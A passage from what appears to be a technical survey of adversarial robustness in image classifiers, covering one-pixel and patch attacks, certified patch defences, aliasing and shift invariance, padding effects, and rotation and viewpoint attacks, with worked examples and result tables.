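The smallest possible patch is one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for single-pixel changes using only the network's output class probabilities, without gradients. Their search starts with 400 random candidates, each with a position and a colour. In every round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones and keeps each only if it works better than the one it would replace.

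On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, the attack changed the answer for 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified images, depending on which of three CNNs it targeted. The often-quoted figures of 63.5% to 72.9% come from a noisier version of the dataset and include images that the networks had already misclassified. Against AlexNet on ImageNet, where one pixel is about 0.002% of the image, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of 150 images.

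Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are so sensitive because many small effects add up. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be necessary to explain the sensitivity. But a one-pixel attack makes a large change to its pixel. On the noisier images, it altered each colour channel by an average of 123 to 145 on the 0–255 scale. The result therefore shows another way to mislead a network, but it does not count against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of attacks that change every pixel slightly.

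Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared each layer's feature maps in a ResNet with and without a change to one pixel of the input. The difference began at one point and spread, and in one example it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map. Some failed attacks spread just as far, so spreading alone cannot explain why an attack succeeds. In one failed attack, the network's confidence in the right answer fell only from 100% to 99%.

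They also took successful attacks and made the same colour change at a different pixel. At an adjacent pixel, the attack still worked in 31.3% of cases for the ResNet and 33.1% for LeNet, an older and much smaller CNN, but at a random pixel it worked in only 3.1% and 4.9%.

Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable units are receptive fields rather than individual pixels. This fits the geometry of convolution, because in a 3×3 layer with stride 1, a pixel contributes to nine kernel placements and its horizontal neighbour contributes to six of those, though with different weights. But the experiment included only convolutional networks. A network without convolutions might also be more sensitive in some parts of an image, such as where the object is.

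### A proof from short reach

If wide receptive fields spread a patch's influence, narrow ones should contain it. PatchGuard turns this into a guarantee. Take one row of the image, with receptive fields of width *r* that start every *s* pixels, and a patch of width *p*. A field overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of *p* + *r* − 1 consecutive pixels, from the point where its right edge first touches the patch to the patch's last pixel. Since fields start every *s* pixels, the patch can affect at most

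$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

positions per side. For a 224×224 image, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. This is still a common test size on ImageNet, as in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). A BagNet with 17-pixel windows has *s* = 8 and a final grid of 26×26 positions. The patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions per side, or 36 of 676. With 33-pixel windows it could affect 64 of 576, and in ResNet-50 all 49 of 49.

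A small receptive field is not enough by itself, because averaging the local scores would still let those 36 positions determine the result. PatchGuard therefore replaces the average. For each class, it sets negative local scores to zero, removes the 6×6 window with the highest total and adds up the rest.

Suppose a wrong class has evidence *t* outside the patch's window, and the attacker puts evidence *e* inside it. PatchGuard removes the window with the most evidence, which contains some amount *e′* ≥ *e*. What remains is

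$$t+e-e'\le t.$$

The wrong class cannot end up with more than *t*, however large the attacker makes *e*. The attacker can at worst erase all of the right class's evidence in the patch's window, and PatchGuard then removes one more window itself.

Suppose a picture of a cat contains 400 units of evidence for "cat" and 260 for "dog". At one patch location, the window holds 40 units for "cat" and 20 for "dog", and the strongest remaining "cat" window holds 50. Under any attack at that location, "cat" keeps at least 400 − 40 − 50 = 310 units and "dog" has at most 260 − 20 = 240, so the answer stays "cat". If "cat" stays ahead of every wrong class in the same comparison at all 441 window positions, no patch of this size can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this proof succeeds and the answer is right.

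On ImageNet, PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Ordinary ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and no guarantee. On the ten classes of ImageNette, PatchGuard reached 95.0% clean and 86.7% certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues masked out the strongest evidence for the right class while training the BagNet, so that it learned to use the rest of the image. With ordinary training, the certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 13.3%.

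### What short reach gives up

PatchGuard can use a BagNet that adds up evidence from windows 17 pixels wide. Minsky and Papert proved that this kind of machine cannot detect connectedness. CycleNet, which did well on Pathfinder, and transformers have the opposite problem, because a patch anywhere in the image can affect every output. ImageNet accuracy probably understates what a network loses by looking only at small windows, because local features are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs.

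Using information from across an image can also help expose an attack. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) checks whether the regions and objects in a scene fit together, which a network limited to small windows cannot do. It generally detected attacks better when the scene contained more objects.

PatchCleanser, a later defence by some of PatchGuard's developers, doesn't need small receptive fields because it masks parts of the image before the network processes it. The masks are chosen so that any patch of the assumed size is fully covered by at least one of them. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks.

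If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, one mask covers it completely, and the answer is then right whatever second mask is added. If a first mask leads to a wrong answer, adding the mask that covers the patch changes it to the right one. This proves that PatchCleanser can identify the right answer by checking which answer stays the same under every second mask. The method works with any classifier, including those with receptive fields that span the whole image, but 36 masks require up to 666 passes through the network (36 single masks and 630 pairs).

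*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The first part of its network has a small receptive field and runs once. PatchCURE then applies the pairs of masks to the resulting feature map, so only the second part, which can have a large receptive field, has to run many times. The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. The ViT versions of PatchCURE limit attention to small groups of image squares.

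| Defence | Region behind each masked feature | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 17×17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 17×17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 33×33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet | 45×45 | 72.4% | 34.9% | 133 |
| PatchCURE, ViT | 32×32 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| PatchCURE, ViT | 224×32 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
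| PatchCleanser, ViT | single pixels | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2 |

In the three BagNet versions of PatchCURE, clean accuracy rises by 7 points and certified accuracy falls by 9 as the windows grow from 17 to 45 pixels. PatchCleanser does better on both measures by masking the pixels themselves, but it is about 90 times slower than the undefended ViT. A network can therefore combine distant parts of an image and still be provably robust if the defence removes the patch first. The two rows with 17-pixel windows also show how much results improved through better training and masking, with no change in reach.

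Some defences only raise an alarm when they find a patch, which is easier than recovering the right label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one such defence, PatchGuard++, which extends PatchGuard by comparing predictions under different masks. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, PatchGuard++ had a certified accuracy of 49.8%. A full ViT with a similar check reached 74.3% but processed only 2.5 images per second.

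### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

All these guarantees depend on an assumed patch size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extended PatchCleanser to classifiers that give one image several labels. Its guarantees were fairly strong for patches of up to 2% of the image, weaker from 8%, and nearly worthless at 32%. A person would easily notice a patch that large, but many systems run without anyone checking the images.

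Another limitation is that certified accuracy describes clean test images, whereas a system in use may receive an image that already carries a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that such an input cannot be certified by checking that the answer stays the same under every pair of masks if it is a successful attack on a certified image, because the patch makes the unmasked answer wrong and one of the masks makes it right again. Their method adds more masks to detect whether the input contains a patch and to allow for a second one. On ImageNet pictures that already carried a patch 16 pixels wide, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1%, while PatchCURE failed completely.

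The masks can also cause errors. When *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, it certified only 1.7% of images with one CNN and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. Normally trained networks often misclassified the signs once masks covered part of them. Training with masks raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The study trained each network only once, so the exact gains are uncertain, but gains of more than 50 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Each image required 666 passes through the network, which would be difficult to run in a moving car.

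## One-pixel shifts, downsampling and image borders

Changing one pixel can make a CNN misclassify a photograph, and so can shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel, which a person would not notice. Such a shift changes an ordinary CNN's prediction for a sizeable share of photographs. Stride, which breaks exact shift equivariance, causes most of the instability, and zero padding adds to it.

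### How downsampling makes position matter

Max pooling with a width and stride of 2 turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one step to the left and the first value wraps round to the end, the pooled pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Global average pooling would give 0.5 for the first output and 1 for the second, which is enough to change a classification.

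The example comes from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019), which splits max pooling into two steps. The first step takes the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and is shift-equivariant. The second step keeps every other value, which breaks the equivariance. It keeps 0, 1, 0, 1 if it starts from the first value and 1, 1, 1, 1 if it starts from the second. Shifting the image by one pixel amounts to switching between these two sampling grids.

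The sampling theorem, a classical result of signal processing, states when this switch is harmless. Samples capture a signal fully only if there are more than two of them for each cycle of its finest repeating pattern. A layer with stride *s* keeps one value in every *s*, so the highest frequency in its input has to satisfy

$$f_{\max}<\frac{1}{2s}\ \text{cycles per pixel}.$$

Downsampling with a stride of 2 preserves a repeating pattern only if the pattern's period is longer than four pixels. The alternating row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two pixels. Stride 2 turns it into 1, 1, 1, 1, or into 0, 0, 0, 0 if the row has moved by one pixel. The fine pattern becomes a uniform area whose brightness depends on where the pattern started. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second.

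Aliasing accounts exactly for the result of the pooling example. The row of maxima repeats 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the sum of a constant, an alternating pattern and a slower wave:

$$(0,1,1,1)=\tfrac34(1,1,1,1)+\tfrac14(-1,1,-1,1)+\tfrac12(-1,0,1,0).$$

The slower wave averages to zero on either grid. The alternating part becomes a constant −¼ on one grid and +¼ on the other, so the average is 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second, instead of the true 0.75.

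If a feature map does satisfy the sampling condition, global average pooling gives the same result on every grid. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove this in two steps. Under the condition, a fixed function *B* can reconstruct the response *r* at any position from the values at the sampled positions $x_i$. Adding up the reconstruction over all positions then gives

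$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where *K* is the same for every sample. Apart from border effects, the sum on the left stays the same when the image moves, so the sum over the samples does too. But nothing in an ordinary CNN enforces the condition. A unit that responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its receptive field produces a sharp spike in its feature map, and a stride of 2 either keeps the spike or skips it.

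### How often the answer changes

Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the most probable class changed. It changed for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network, when they moved the crop within a larger photograph. It changed for 11% to 29% when they shrank the photographs to 100 pixels on the shorter side and placed them on a black background. The often-quoted figure of 30% refers to such small embedded pictures. They moved every image by the same small step and did not search for the most damaging shift.

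Training on randomly cropped photographs helps mainly with images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to frame a subject in similar ways. For example, nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet appear in close-up with the face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test image was by comparing its network features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though training had included the same kind of shift.

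The simplest fix is to remove stride altogether. On CIFAR-10, a small CNN without downsampling was perfectly stable, even on images of sizes absent from its training data, and about as accurate as one with downsampling, at roughly 80%. But running every layer at full resolution takes too much computation for large photographs.

### Blurring and adaptive sampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang's blur pooling takes the maximum at every position, averages neighbouring values with weights such as ¼, ½, ¼, and then discards every other value. In the example, the two grids give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The outputs still differ, but both have the correct average of 0.75. The same blur can be used before the downsampling in a strided convolution.

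Zhang measured the benefit by consistency, which is how often a network gives two shifted versions of an image the same label. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies had a consistency of 88.1%, and the widest blur filter raised it to 98.1%. With shifted copies in training, the gain was smaller, from 96.6% to 98.8%. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-50's consistency by a modest 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although it removes information.

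Blurring doesn't solve the problem, partly because a nonlinear function follows it. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a row with a single bright pixel becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and sampling, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the pixel moves over by one. Both rows add up to 8, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 will respond to the second row and not the first, so the output still depends on the pixel's position. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small embedded pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

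Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling avoids this by making the two samples identical rather than just similar. With a stride of 2, an image has four possible grids, and a shift only changes their order. Their layer computes the sum of squares on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. In the pooling example, which has only two grids, the sums are 2 for 0, 1, 0, 1 and 4 for 1, 1, 1, 1. The layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 1 wherever the row starts, so any later ReLU receives the same values.

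The table gives the consistency of ResNet-18, trained without shifted copies of the images. In a wrapped shift, pixels that leave on one side return on the other. In a cropped shift, those pixels are lost and new ones enter on the other side. The networks use circular padding in the wrapped columns and zero padding in the cropped columns.

| Downsampling | ImageNet, wrapped | CIFAR-10, wrapped | CIFAR-10, cropped |
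|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blur, width 5 | 87.9% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive and blur | 99.98% | 100% | 96.3% |

The perfect scores also hold for images unlike the training data. On CIFAR-10 pictures turned upside down, adaptive sampling remained 100% consistent, while consistency fell to 89.2% with blurring and 84.9% with training on shifted copies. On cropped shifts, however, adaptive sampling did no better than the wide blur. Small differences at the border grow and spread inwards from layer to layer, so a network can lose its invariance even without downsampling. Since a moving camera produces cropped shifts, the guarantee covers a case that rarely occurs in practice.

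### Realistic shifts and newer models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested whether larger models and much more data had solved the problem. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and moved the crop by a few pixels, with the object always fully visible. Their models included DINOv2 and open-CLIP, both trained on enormous image collections, and an alias-free version of the CNN ConvNeXt. The table shows how often the label changed. In the two right-hand columns, an attacker picks the worst shift within the limit.

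| Model | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 12.4% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 30.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.9% |

Newer models are therefore steadier than ResNet-50 in some cases, but none is invariant. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN trained on ImageNet alone, was slightly steadier than DINOv2, a transformer trained on far more images. The best-known figure from this work, that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images, is higher, but it comes from a stricter test than whether the label changes. The researchers looked up the most similar picture to each image among 1,300 of the same class, and counted the images for which some one-pixel shift led to a different picture. Such changes matter for image search and other systems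 that use a model's features directly, but the figure does not mean that the model misclassifies 40% of shifted photographs.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A simple fixed formula scores every 140×140 crop of a 224×224 picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. If the picture shifts, the same crop usually scores highest again. The original and its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different crops between them, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every version. If each of the 87 × 87 is equally likely to score highest, the network receives an identical input in at least (83/87)² ≈ 91% of cases, whatever one-pixel shift the attacker picks. With DINOv2, the share of labels that the worst one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

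Transformers also have a stride problem. Cutting an image into 16×16 patches is the same operation as a convolution with a 16×16 kernel and a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A shift of exactly 16 pixels preserves the patches but pairs them with different position vectors. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared several transformers under cropped shifts of up to six pixels, and the plain ViT lost the most accuracy. Under shifts of a fraction of a pixel, the plain ViT did better than designs that combine attention with convolution.

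They then removed aliasing from one of those combined designs, XCiT. They blurred before each downsampling, computed the nonlinear functions at a higher resolution, and left out the position vectors. XCiT's form of attention needed no change, because its weights come from sums over all positions, which a shift does not change. With wrapped edges, the consistency of the small version rose from 91.4% to 99.5% for whole-pixel shifts and from 89.8% to 99.4% for half-pixel shifts. Adaptive sampling reached 100% for whole pixels but only 94.0% for half pixels, since a half-pixel shift changes the values on every grid. The alias-free model took 487 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 69 hours for the original. The longer training time may explain why few widely used models include these changes.

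Chatbots that accept images have shown the same kind of instability. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash simple questions about 560 photographs, then shifted each photograph sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, wrapping the edges around. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. A given shift changed the answer in 8% of cases with GPT-4o and 7% with Gemini. Both models are now old, and there do not seem to be comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026.

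A related weakness still appears in more recent tests. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed pictures on a larger blank canvas and found that vision-language models answered less accurately when the picture was in the top left corner than when it was in the centre. The models had evidently learned to rely on the content being in the middle. Padding on two sides reduced accuracy by at most 10%. Padding on only one side reduced it by 5% to 18%, although it added fewer image patches, probably because the very long or tall images pushed the position signals outside the range seen in training.

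### Does less aliasing make attacks harder?

Removing aliasing clearly helps against an attacker who can only move the image. Michaeli and Soudry let the attacker choose among 169 wrapped shifts, up to six pixels in each direction, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The attacker needs no gradients, because trying every shift is enough. The attack lowered the accuracy of the small XCiT from 82.0% to 70.9%, but that of the alias-free version only from 81.8% to 81.3%. In the smallest version of the model, removing aliasing raised accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 69.9%. The researchers changed the network and then measured the effect. Training also differed slightly in batch size, but this is unlikely to explain gains of 10 and 19 points.

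For attacks that change pixel values, such as PGD, much of the evidence about aliasing is correlational. One way to measure aliasing is to compare a feature map downsampled with the network's own stride to the same map downsampled after removing every frequency above the sampling limit. In Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, this difference is much smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training at every downsampling layer. In a smaller ResNet with one more downsampling stage, the reduction occurs mostly in the earlier layers, and the last stage aliases about as much as with ordinary training.

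Aliasing and robustness also change together during training. Networks trained against FGSM sometimes lose all their resistance to PGD within a few epochs (passes through the training images). This happened around epoch 70 in one run of the Wide ResNet and around epoch 180 in one run of the smaller ResNet. Both times, aliasing rose sharply at the same point and stayed high. In five training runs, a rule that stopped training when aliasing rose by about a third picked the same epoch as direct tests with PGD, and took about 0.9 seconds per epoch instead of 1.3.

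None of this establishes that aliasing causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine patterns, as the experiments on texture and shape suggested. A network that ignores fine patterns will have smoother feature maps and therefore less aliasing, even if aliasing plays no part in the attack. The collapse during FGSM training could bring back a dependence on fine patterns, with aliasing as a by-product. The stopping rule uses aliasing only as a warning sign, so it works whether or not aliasing is a cause.

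A causal test must change the downsampling and hold the rest of the network fixed. Zhang's experiments did this for accidental damage. The widest blur filter used on ImageNet lowered ResNet-50's average error on corrupted pictures from 60.6% to 58.1%. In short clips made by slightly changing a single picture, the share of consecutive frames that the network labelled differently fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. These gains are small, and they do not show how the network would do under PGD. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, list downsampling among the components that earlier research found to affect adversarial robustness significantly. But there is also evidence that greater shift invariance can make a network easier to attack, so fewer label changes under shifts do not guarantee more resistance to PGD.

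### What the border reveals

A convolution applies the same weights everywhere and should have no way of detecting where it is in the image. Zero padding gives it one. Take a perfectly uniform row of six ones and a kernel that adds up three neighbours. Three layers with zero padding produce

$$\begin{aligned}&2,\;3,\;3,\;3,\;3,\;2\\&5,\;8,\;9,\;9,\;8,\;5\\&13,\;22,\;26,\;26,\;22,\;13.\end{aligned}$$

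The input contains no information about position, but the output varies with distance to the nearest edge. Each layer extends this effect one pixel further inwards. With circular padding, every value in the last row would be 27.

Position information from image borders remains after global average pooling. Consider a kernel that copies each value one place to the right. If the row contains a single bright pixel of value 1, the output adds up to 1, unless the pixel is at the right-hand edge, where its copy falls outside the row and the total is 0. Three such layers detect whether the pixel is in one of the last three places. Kayhan and van Gemert showed in 2020 that convolutional layers can exploit absolute location, and Chaman and Dokmanić cite their work as evidence that border effects destroy shift invariance.

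Gavrikov and Keuper cite the same work for the seemingly opposite conclusion that zero padding increases invariance. Both conclusions can be true, depending on how wide the padding is. If the frame of zeros is wide enough for the output to include every placement of the kernel that touches the image, the copied pixel no longer disappears and the total is always 1. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) uses this approach in a network that measures how similar two images look. Changing the padding of the convolutions and widening it in the blur layers made the network less sensitive to shifts. Wider padding also requires more computation and memory.

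A convolution with stride can process the left and right edges of an image differently. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and one ring of zeros, applied to an image 224 pixels wide, starts on the left-hand column of zeros and moves two pixels at a time. Its last placement ends on the last column of the image, so it never reaches the right-hand column of zeros. The zeros therefore affect the left edge of the feature map but not the right. ResNet-50 halves the width five times, from 224 to 7, and the width before each halving is even, so the imbalance recurs at every step. With an input 225 pixels wide, the widths before each halving would be 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, and the kernel would use the zeros on both sides each time.

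Alsallakh and colleagues linked such even widths to blind spots, places where artefacts from the padding cause a network to lose visual features. Gavrikov and Keuper, summarising that work, report that switching to odd widths improved accuracy. An attacker who can choose where an object appears in the frame could use a blind spot, though the work concerned ordinary errors, not attacks.

### Padding under attack

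Gavrikov and Keuper measured the effect of padding on robustness. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with each of four kinds of padding: zero, circular, reflect (which mirrors the image at its edge) and replicate (which repeats the outermost pixel). They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard battery of white-box and black-box attacks. The table gives accuracy under attack. The networks with ordinary training were attacked with a much smaller perturbation budget than those with adversarial training, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

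| Padding | Ordinary training, 3×3 kernels | Ordinary training, 9×9 kernels | Adversarial training, 3×3 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.5% | 39.2% | 36.9% |
| Reflect | 5.8% | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| Replicate | 4.9% | 36.4% | 35.9% |
| Circular | 4.7% | 30.5% | 32.1% |

Zero padding did best in all three columns, despite its artificial edges. After adversarial training, its lead over reflect padding was negligible, and reflect padding was more accurate on clean images (73.1% against 71.8%). The ranking also depends on the attack. Averaged over the individual attacks, reflect or replicate padding did best after adversarial training. AutoAttack's combined result doesn't show this because AutoAttack starts with a variant of PGD, against which zero padding is strongest, and runs the other attacks only on images the model still classifies correctly.

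Circular padding, which the proof of exact shift equivariance requires, was the least robust choice in every column. Removing one source of position information can therefore reduce robustness. But these networks still had ordinary stride, so the result doesn't show that a fully shift-invariant network would be less robust.

Kernel size mattered far more than padding type in ordinary training. With zero padding, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 9×9 raised accuracy under the small-budget attacks by about 31 points and lowered clean accuracy by two. After adversarial training, the same change added less than one point. Larger kernels come with wider padding, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects, although Gavrikov and Keuper think the kernels are the more likely cause.

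Gavrikov and Keuper averaged the changes that successful attacks made at each pixel position. With an L-infinity budget, the changes were spread fairly evenly over the image, except in the outermost pixels and their close neighbours, which the PGD variant changed more than the rest and a black-box attack changed less. With an L2 budget, the changes were concentrated in the centre, where the objects in CIFAR-10 usually are. Adversarial training removed most of the irregularities under L-infinity attacks.

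Removing padding from the convolutions made the network less accurate under attack, which suggests that padding itself is not the weak point. Accuracy under the PGD variant fell from 15.2% to 9.8% with ordinary training and from 40.2% to 38.6% with adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell as well. The comparison is partly confounded because each unpadded convolution also shrinks its feature map, which left the deepest maps with 4×4 positions instead of 8×8. Enlarging the pictures to 48×48 pixels restored the size of the maps, but accuracy under attack with ordinary training then dropped to 0.2%. The larger pictures gave the attacker more pixels to change, but Gavrikov and Keuper think this advantage is too small to explain the whole drop. All these results come from one small network and one set of well-centred pictures, and padding may matter more where objects often appear near the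 edge.

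## Rotation, scale and viewpoint

Shifting an image leaves its small patterns intact except at the border, so the same kernels respond to them in new places. Rotating the image, resizing it or moving the camera changes the patterns. An ordinary CNN has no built-in way to handle these changes and has to learn to do so from its training images.

Average accuracy measures how well a network classifies images under randomly chosen rotations or viewpoints. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed change, since an attacker could pick any of them. A network's worst-case accuracy can be close to zero even when its average accuracy is respectable.

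### An edge filter on turned and enlarged images

The kernel in the opening example subtracts the left column of a 3×3 window from the right column. Here is its output for an upright edge and for the same edge turned anticlockwise by 45, 90 and 180 degrees:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}\to 3\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\to 2\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to 0\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}\to -3$$

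If the vertical edge moves sideways, the response of 3 moves with it. If the edge rotates, the response shrinks and then changes sign, and a ReLU replaces the response of −3 with 0.

Resizing before convolution also gives a different result from resizing after it. For example, convolving the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with the kernel −1, 0, 1, using zero padding, gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Doubling the width of this output gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, but doubling the width of the row before convolving gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0.

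A CNN therefore needs separate kernels for different sizes as well as different orientations, both of edges and of the eyes and wheels that later layers detect by combining edges.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it by roughly 10% of its size (3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet). The attacker tries 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and needs only the network's outputs. The table gives the accuracy of ResNets after three kinds of training.

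| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Rotating an image lowers accuracy more than shifting it. With ordinary training on ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was 45.0% for rotations alone and 60.4% for shifts alone. Cut-off image corners do not explain the errors, because worst-case accuracy was even lower (15.4%) when a black frame kept the whole picture in view.

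Gradients work well for finding pixel changes but helped little in finding rotations and shifts. An attack that took 200 gradient steps left 63.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as one random transformation. Trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 47.8%. The loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low peaks, and a gradient method stops at the nearest one. In pixel space, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from almost any starting point. A grid search is also feasible for three numbers (an angle and two shifts) but not for 150,528 pixel values.

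Worst-case accuracy cannot be calculated from average accuracy, because errors are concentrated on certain images. If errors were spread randomly across images, only 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, of ImageNet images would be classified correctly under each of ten random transformations, but nearly half were.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies helped greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised average accuracy by five points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image worked much better but took about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues then added voting, in which the network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies and the most common label is used. With both methods, worst-case accuracy reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These figures are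 upper limits, since testing a finer grid of rotations and shifts might reveal more errors. Adversarial training against pixel changes gave no comparable protection, and on MNIST it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

### Attacks through three-dimensional pose

An attacker who can turn the object or choose the camera position has more options. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 83.2% of typical views but, for the median object, only 3.09% of the random poses. The 3.09% is an average over those poses, not a worst case. It is a poor guide to errors on everyday photographs, because the poses include upside-down and distant objects and most of the correct answers came from poses close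 to the camera.

A second experiment came closer to a worst case. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly, changed one property at a time, tried 100 random values and noted the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 8.0 degrees for pitch, 9.2 for roll and 10.3 for yaw. A 5.4% change in the object's area on the image was also enough.

The same work is often cited for how well these poses transfer to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 barely raised AlexNet's error rate. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, had an error rate of 75.5%, which is hard to interpret without its error rate on random poses.

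Alcorn and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes, so the network had mostly learned the particular objects. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained against a varied set of worst-case viewpoints for each object and reported significant gains for several classifiers.

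Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, extended the attack to real objects. They first train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns an object's appearance from photographs and can render it from new angles. They then search for a whole region of bad viewpoints, because nobody can place a real camera exactly:

$$\max_{p(v)}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p).$$

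Here *v* is the camera's position and direction, *R*(*v*) the rendered picture, *f* the classifier, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss. The entropy *H* is larger when the distribution *p* is more spread out, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. The search needs only the classifier's outputs.

The table gives error rates for 100 synthetic objects, with viewpoints limited to a range meant to keep the objects recognisable to people. The last column uses each object's original 3D model instead of the NeRF's copy.

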